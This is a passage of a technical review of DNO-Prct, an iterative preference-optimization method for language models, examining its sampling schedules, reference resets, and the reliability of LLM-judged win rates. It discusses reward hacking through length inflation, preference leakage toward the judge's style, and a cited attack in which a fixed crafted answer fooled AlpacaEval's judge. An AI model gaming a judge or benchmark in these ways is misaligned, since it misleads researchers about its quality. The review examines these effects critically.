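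Their results are partly compatible with DNO-Prct's large batches. Shuffling lowered performance only when it made the order much more random. Full shuffling also hurt performance less on two of three tasks as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. When they replaced the contrastive loss with one that trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

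### Sampling every few updates

The schedule of DNO-Prct lies between these two extremes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested schedules in between by varying how many updates DPO makes before the trainer copies the new weights to the model that generates responses. Training is fully online if the trainer copies the weights after every update, and offline if it never copies them, so that every response comes from the starting model. The paper calls the settings in between semi-online.

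The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was trained in two sets of runs. One used mathematics problems with known answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The other used 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The table also includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark of user instructions.

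| Method | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4-Turbo judge (%) | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4o judge (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
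| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was clearly the worst of the trained models on every measure. On mathematics, sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling at every update. On the chat prompts, sampling every five or ten updates came close to fully online training on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, the run with an interval of ten scored closer to offline DPO than to online DPO.

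LC win rates above 80% for an 8-billion-parameter model suggest that the model partly learned what such judges favor. Lanchantin and colleagues concede that the student may have exploited the reward model's preference for long answers. Training only on chat prompts also lowered the student's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, much as DNO-Prct lowered the original student's GSM8K score. Training on a mix of chat and math prompts avoided this drop.

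*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* compares DNO-Prct's sampling to this semi-online regime, but DNO-Prct goes 950 updates or more without new samples, about ten times the longest interval in the 2025 study. Lanchantin and colleagues found even 100 updates too unstable on chat prompts, although 100 updates there meant three passes over their 1,000 prompts. Their learning rate was also 50 times lower than the usual one in the original DNO experiments, so their policies probably changed less with each update. None of the experiments here tests intervals as long as DNO-Prct's.

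### Resetting the reference

Resetting the reference in each iteration lets the policy move further than a fixed reference would, since the penalty measures distance only from the latest reference. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that updating both the reference and the source of the samples can shift the policies that training can reach towards better responses.

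The benefit depended on the task. For online DPO on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues had to update the reference along with the sampler, because with a fixed reference, responses became extremely short and accuracy on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, and the unstable runs then shortened answers too much. For the chat prompts, which resemble DNO's data, all their DPO runs kept the starting model as the reference and still improved greatly. They also cite 2024 work by Wenda Xu's group in which semi-online DPO could outperform fully online DPO when the trainer updated the reference more often.

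Updating the reference also carries mistakes forward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains how this happens in iterative DPO. Noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, and that policy becomes the reference for the next. Resetting the reference also compounds the error, for the reason Kim and colleagues gave. If one exact update doubles the odds of a flawed response that the annotator wrongly favours, six updates on the same ratings multiply the odds by 64, whereas with a fixed reference they would only double.

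An error in DNO-Prct can also spread through the samples, because a distorted policy generates the next batch. Look-back can spread errors too, because it reuses old pairs with their old ratings.

Fresh samples can, however, correct some mistakes. In the original run, the student's training responses averaged 162 words at first, 671 after one iteration and 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues describe the jump to 671 as computation wasted on a spurious signal. The length may have fallen later because the annotator marked down the longest answers once the student began to write them, although the prompts also changed. Resampling can correct a flaw only if the annotator detects it, and a bias that the annotator applies in every round will keep accumulating.

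Instability can arise even without annotation errors. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis of DPO and IPO that careless choices of sampling and reference can make policies oscillate or lose their variety, though some settings avoid both problems. Lanchantin and colleagues observed the loss of variety in their mathematics runs. The entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures how varied its choices are, fell sharply in every regime except the offline one, where their measurement could not have detected a fall. Entropy fell less on chat prompts. DNO-Prct learns by comparing five samples with each other, so it would learn little if they were nearly identical. Neither DNO study measured the diversity of its samples.

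### Keeping old pairs

The Synopsys group tested look-back by training without any pairs from earlier iterations. The LC win rate against GPT-4o was 35.0%, or 8.9 points below the full recipe in the same set of ablations. But this run started from a fine-tuned checkpoint and the full recipe did not. The proper comparison is with the two-stage run, which started from a fine-tuned checkpoint and used look-back:

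| Run, three iterations | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start, with look-back | 44.92 | 45.14 | 68.96 | 69.30 | 4,342 |
| Fine-tuned start, without look-back | 35.00 | 41.61 | 50.10 | 67.45 | 2,489 |

The LC win rate fell by 9.9 points against GPT-4o and 18.9 against GPT-4-0613. The raw win rate fell by 3.5 and 1.9 points, which could be chance. As with the teacher's response, nearly all the apparent benefit comes from the length correction, and the better run produced much longer answers.

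The two runs should have been alike through the first iteration, which has no earlier pairs to carry over. After that iteration, the run with look-back had an LC win rate of 36.9% and a raw win rate of 38.2%. The run without look-back ended two iterations later with a slightly lower LC win rate and a slightly higher raw one. If the runs did start alike, two more rounds of sampling, rating and training without the old pairs barely changed either win rate.

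*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* suggests that a model which no longer sees earlier pairs returns to behaviour that training had already penalised. Rosset and colleagues gave the same reason for using look-back. This hypothesis is plausible for a method that resets its reference, because after the reset nothing else in the loss refers to earlier rounds. However, the Synopsys group looked only at overall scores, not at whether old faults came back. A simpler explanation is that old pairs add training data, so removing them also removes many updates. Replacing the old pairs with an equal number of new ones would distinguish the two explanations.

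Other iterative methods work without old pairs. Nan and colleagues trained for three iterations with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each, almost the same schedule as DNO-Prct, without keeping earlier data. They also trained every configuration three times and reported the spread. Neither DNO study did this, so a ten-point drop in one run is hard to interpret, given that two margin-two runs of the re-implementation differed by 6.2 points.

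### More iterations or more prompts

Rosset and colleagues suspected that the number of iterations matters more than the number of samples in each, but the original runs could not settle this. The semi-online experiments support the guess more directly. On chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, with 32 prompts per update, so each prompt was used about 48 times. Returning to the same prompts with new responses was enough for large gains on AlpacaEval. DNO-Prct never samples twice from the same prompt and used between 60,000 and 600,000 prompts. Still, the two methods differ in many respects, and AlpacaEval's 805 general requests may not reveal what a student misses by training on so few prompts.

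Resampling more often need not cost much more, because the cost of rating depends on the number of responses, which stays the same if a developer divides a fixed set of prompts into six iterations instead of three. More iterations add time for switching between sampling, rating and training, but some of these steps can overlap. Rosset and colleagues suggest rating responses as soon as they are ready instead of waiting for the whole batch, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that the generator can work through all the prompts of an interval in parallel. A direct test would split the same 60,000 prompts into three, six and twelve iterations and keep the total number of updates constant.

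### The missing control

By 2026 the advantage of repeated sampling was widely accepted. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) states that iterative DPO consistently outperforms offline DPO, and aims to reduce the cost of generating and annotating new responses. However, neither study has shown how much of DNO-Prct's gain comes from repetition.

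The offline DPO baselines don't isolate the effect of resampling, because they trained on other models' answers under different rating and pairing rules. In the re-implementation, the last two iterations added 6.3 points to Llama's LC win rate against GPT-4o. Those points might come from fresh samples, but the student also trained on two more sets of prompts and for longer. Without the teacher's responses, the iterative run had almost the same LC win rate as offline DPO, although the two runs had different data and training budgets.

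The Synopsys group describe the experiment that would settle whether resampling helps, but they did not run it. Offline DPO would start from the same model and train on pairs from the first iteration, with the same pairing rule, teacher responses, prompt coverage and number of updates as the full run. To match the prompt coverage, the starting model would have to answer all three sets of prompts, and GPT-4o would have to rate the answers. This would cost about as much as the full run.

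Lanchantin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different method, DPO. Their offline runs trained on the starting model's responses, with preferences from the same source as in the online runs. On the chat prompts, the reference was fixed in all runs, so only the resampling differed. Offline DPO achieved 46% of online DPO's gain in LC win rate with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 44% with GPT-4o. On Math500 it achieved 56%, though the online runs also updated their reference. Resampling therefore accounted for roughly half of online DPO's improvement.

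That share may not hold for DNO-Prct. With only 1,000 chat prompts, an offline run soon trains on the same responses again while the online run gets new ones, which probably widened the gap between them. DNO-Prct also uses far fewer fresh batches, and its pairs include a stronger teacher's answers from the start, so its first iteration may account for more of the total gain.

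## How far the win rates can be trusted

The evidence for DNO-Prct consists mostly of win rates, and a language model decided all of them. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was the teacher, annotator, judge and opponent, and GPT-4o had the same four roles in the re-implementation. The students in the re-implementation also trained on a lot of text from GPT-4o, which wrote the preferred response in 23% to 67% of the selected pairs in each iteration, according to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

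A rising win rate could mean that the student's answers got better, or only that they match the judge's preferences more closely. Several studies have measured how much a judge's preferences can affect win rates, though none used DNO.

### Students that share the judge's taste

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same model writes the training data and judges the result. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. They compared the fine-tuned models in pairs, using the models that had written their training answers as judges.

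The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under the two teachers. It is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over both students. If each student's win rate averages 50% across the two teachers, a score of 18.4% means that each student wins about 59% of the time when its own teacher judges and about 41% when the other teacher does.

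| Setting | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, judges from the same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, judges from an older series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, DPO instead of fine-tuning | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

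The re-implementation cites the average in the first row, about 24%, as a warning about its own results. This figure is a relative measure of how much two judges disagree, so it can't be subtracted from a DNO win rate. It also depends heavily on which judges are compared. Both pairs with high leakage include Gemini, while the score for GPT-4o and Llama is close to zero. That could mean that neither favours its own student, or that the two have similar preferences. In the second case, the re-implementation's runs with Llama ratings would still have trained the student towards responses that GPT-4o prefers.

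The training method also matters. In most rows, the students learned to imitate their teacher's answers. In the DPO row, the students first trained on human-written data, and the teacher then supplied only preferences between two responses. DNO-Prct falls between these cases because it uses the DPO loss but includes the teacher's text in many pairs. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of the teacher's data in the training mix, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

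The re-implementation's run without teacher responses resembles the DPO row, and its student still gained more than five points on both the LC and the raw win rate. A leakage score of 2.7% means a shift of only one or two points in an even contest, so leakage of that size would not explain the whole gain. But the student was trained on three rounds of GPT-4o's ratings, and Li and colleagues tested only one round.

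The leakage seems to come through style. GPT-4o recognised its own student's answers only 52% of the time in a pairwise test, which is close to chance, but a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers before judging, removing stylistic habits cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, whereas many AlpacaEval prompts are open-ended.

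### Whether the judge favours its own answers

A judge may also favor its own text. In the DNO experiments this would lower the student's score, because the judge, GPT-4o, also wrote the main opponent's answers. It could still inflate the gain from training, because the bias would lower the student's score less as the student picked up GPT-4o's style.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), models judged news summaries and favoured their own. All three models could pick out their own text more than half the time. When fine-tuning made a model better or worse at recognising its own text, its self-preference rose or fell in proportion. This suggests that a model acting as judge responds to authorship, or to something closely tied to it.

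However, a strong model's own answers may be better than the alternatives. To account for this, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is known. Self-preference is harmful when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this count is too high. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to assess the answers to it, and may choose its own by guessing. As a control, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and counted as self-preference only the extra votes that the judge's own answer received. They repeated four earlier studies with this control and attributed about 90% of the measured self-preference, on average, to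 the judge's uncertainty. Half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

The remaining bias was not always small. On AlpacaEval prompts, the control reduced the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B from 39.1% to 6.8%. For the Qwen 2.5 judges, the corrected figure was about zero for models of up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9% for the 7B model, 9.2% for the 14B model and 11.9% for the 32B model. If this trend continued, a judge as capable as GPT-4o could have a noticeable bias. These figures cannot be converted into win rates, because they cover only prompts on which other language models had decided that the judge's own answer was the worse one.

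GPT-4o rated the Llama student's responses above its own by the third iteration, despite any bias it had as an annotator.

### Why the answers grew longer

In both studies, the students' answers grew much longer with training. In the original six-iteration run, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,174 characters to 2,683, with a peak of 3,033 after the fourth iteration. GPT-4-Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters. The training samples in the smaller run also lengthened sharply after one iteration. Rosset and colleagues note that many researchers suspect such growth is a form of reward hacking.

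The re-implementation had the same problem:

| Student | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average characters | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 | 2,173 |
| Mistral 7B, average characters | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 | 1,465 |

The Llama average is partly due to a few very long answers. The median after the third iteration was 2,796 characters, and about 5% of the answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Something similar may have happened to Mistral. After the second iteration, the same policy averaged 2,951 characters when it wrote training samples and 5,365 on AlpacaEval. The two sets of answers used different prompts and different sampling. The AlpacaEval answers used a temperature near zero, which can make small models repeat themselves until they reach the limit. The Synopsys group did not measure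 how many Mistral answers the limit cut off.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites 2024 work by Park's group to explain that DPO can separate preferred from rejected responses by making outputs longer. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and each term before the last includes the log-probability of not stopping. Making the model less likely to stop therefore raises the probability of long responses relative to short ones, regardless of content.

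Suppose a model stops after each token with probability 1/200, so its answers average 200 tokens. If training lowers this probability to 1/400, the average length doubles. The log-ratio of a 300-token response rises by 0.5 relative to that of a 100-token response, because the model has to continue 200 more times to produce the longer one. If the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer, lowering the stopping probability reduces the loss on most pairs at once. Resetting the reference lets the same shift happen again in the next iteration.

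This account depends on preferred responses being longer than rejected ones, and the re-implementation reports their ratings but not their lengths. The offline DPO runs in the table hardly lengthened answers at all, so the loss alone is not enough to make answers longer. The ratings may have contributed to the increase. The rubric calls for concise answers, but nothing in the recipe explicitly controls length. GPT-4o's responses were usually much shorter than the student's, so the increase probably came mainly from pairs in which a student response was preferred.

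One remedy is a length penalty, which a 2024 case study cited by the Synopsys group added to iterative DPO on 7-billion-parameter models. Neither DNO study tried a length penalty.

### How length control works

To compute a model's LC win rate, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fits this logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(the model wins on prompt x) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ_x )

Here θ is the model's quality, d is the difference in length between its answer and the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. The term γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, which the method estimates beforehand from all the models on the leaderboard. The function tanh levels off at 1, so extra length matters less and less. The method then sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probability over the prompts.

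Its developers tested the correction by asking models for either very concise or very detailed answers. GPT-4-Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its LC win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction is incomplete for some models. Asking for detail raised the LC win rate of GPT-4-0613 from 30.2% to 33.8% and that of Claude 2.1 from 25.3% to 30.3%. The detailed answers may have been better than the concise ones, but length could also account for a few points of the LC gain in the DNO studies.

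The correction changes how the headline result compares with larger models. All the scores below have GPT-4-Turbo as judge and opponent:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 1,371 | 22.1 | 35.3 |
| DNO-Prct, six iterations | 2,683 | 34.4 | 33.1 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 |

On the raw measure, the student beat all three larger models by more than 12 points. After the correction, it led Mistral Large by 0.4 points and GPT-4-0613 by 2.9, and it trailed GPT-4-0314. Both leads are within the noise of an 805-prompt test. The claim that the student had overtaken older versions of GPT-4 therefore depends on the version and the measure.

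The formula also becomes less reliable when a model's answers are nearly always longer than the opponent's. If the typical difference is two or three standard deviations, tanh lies between 0.96 and 1 on most prompts. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression can't distinguish it from θ. The fitting procedure discourages large values of φ, which stops developers from gaming the score by cutting off their model's worst answers. But this also means that much of an advantage from uniformly long answers would count as quality.

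A few runaway answers cause the opposite problem by inflating s, so that ordinary differences in length have little influence on the fit. A difference of 1,500 characters gives a tanh of 0.91 when s is 1,000, but only 0.29 when s is 5,000. Runaway answers may also be why the correction raised the full recipe's score in the ablations.

The evidence that LC win rates agree with human votes also comes from the standard set-up, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and opponent. It covers 38 models, and the improvement in agreement over raw win rates had a p-value of 0.07. The re-implementation used a different judge and different opponents, and nobody has checked whether the agreement holds there. Length control also does not correct for the other stylistic habits through which preferences leak.

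### Comparing 33% with later scores

The table compares the original DNO-Prct score with those of later 8-billion-parameter students:

| Method | Starting model | Source of preferences | Judge and opponent | LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO-Prct, original | Orca-2.5 (Mistral 7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 33.1 |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Open-weight preference model | GPT-4-Turbo | 42.6 |
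| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Fixed dataset | GPT-4-Turbo | 44.7 |
| DNO-Prct, re-implementation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 45.3 |

The first three scores use the same benchmark, judge and opponent, so we can say that this judge rated the SimPO model's answers higher than those of the original DNO-Prct student. But Orca-2.5, the DNO-Prct student's starting model, scored only 10.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close successor of SimPO's starting model, scored 27.3% before any further training in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. That 16.5-point difference is larger than the 11.6-point gap between SimPO and DNO-Prct.

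The 45.3% in the last row is not comparable with the other rows, so it does not show a narrow win over SimPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online DPO model scored 23 points lower when the judge was GPT-4o instead of GPT-4-Turbo, far more than the gaps in this table.

Like DNO, INPO aims for a Nash policy, but it was trained without a proprietary model. Its score suggests that such methods can reach a high win rate without using the judge in training, unless the preference model was itself trained on GPT-4's labels.

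Only win rates from the same study, with the same starting model, judge and opponent, allow a direct comparison of training methods. Even these can be affected by leakage, because some methods may fit the student to the judge's preferences more than others. In the original experiments, for example, DNO-Prct trained on GPT-4-Turbo's fresh ratings of the student's answers, while offline DPO used the fixed labels in UltraFeedback.

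A high score also means less now than it did in April 2024. By October 2024, the best verified model on the leaderboard had an LC win rate of 57.5%, and the best community submission had 78.5%. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an LC win rate of 86.5% for a program that gave every prompt the same meaningless answer, crafted to mislead the judge. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, and the length correction added almost ten points because the answer was short.

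The crafted answer was a deliberate attack, and fixed answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The result gives no reason to think that a DNO student exploits the judge, and it doesn't show how much to deduct from the student's score. But it means that a high win rate alone can't establish quality. Researchers still used AlpacaEval in 2026, although the Synopsys group acknowledges that GPT-4o is no longer a frontier judge.

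Overlap between training and test prompts is a smaller concern. The group found 13 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions word for word in their UltraFeedback data. Even if the student won all 13 only because it had seen them, that would add 1.6 points to its raw win rate. They did not search for near-duplicates.

### Evidence that does not depend on a judge

The six reasoning tests are the main results in the original paper that no language model judged, and they favour DNO less when it is compared with a better baseline. DNO-Prct averaged 0.675 on them, while two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.661. Without TruthfulQA, whose questions overlap with the training prompts, the longer fine-tuning averaged 0.692 and DNO-Prct 0.688. The large gains appear only on tests that a GPT-4 model judged.

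Neither DNO paper reports a study with human judges. Such a study could compare the student's answers before and after training, ideally at matched lengths, and check whether people agree with GPT-4's verdicts. The Synopsys group also lists a non-GPT judge and an independent benchmark among the most important missing tests.

Neither paper tests the method on cyclic preferences. AlpacaEval could not test this because it compares each model with one fixed opponent. A policy that always gives the same answer in a cycle could score well against that opponent and still lose to a third policy. A test would require an annotator with known cyclic preferences and several rival policies, which Swamy and colleagues had in their small three-option problem.
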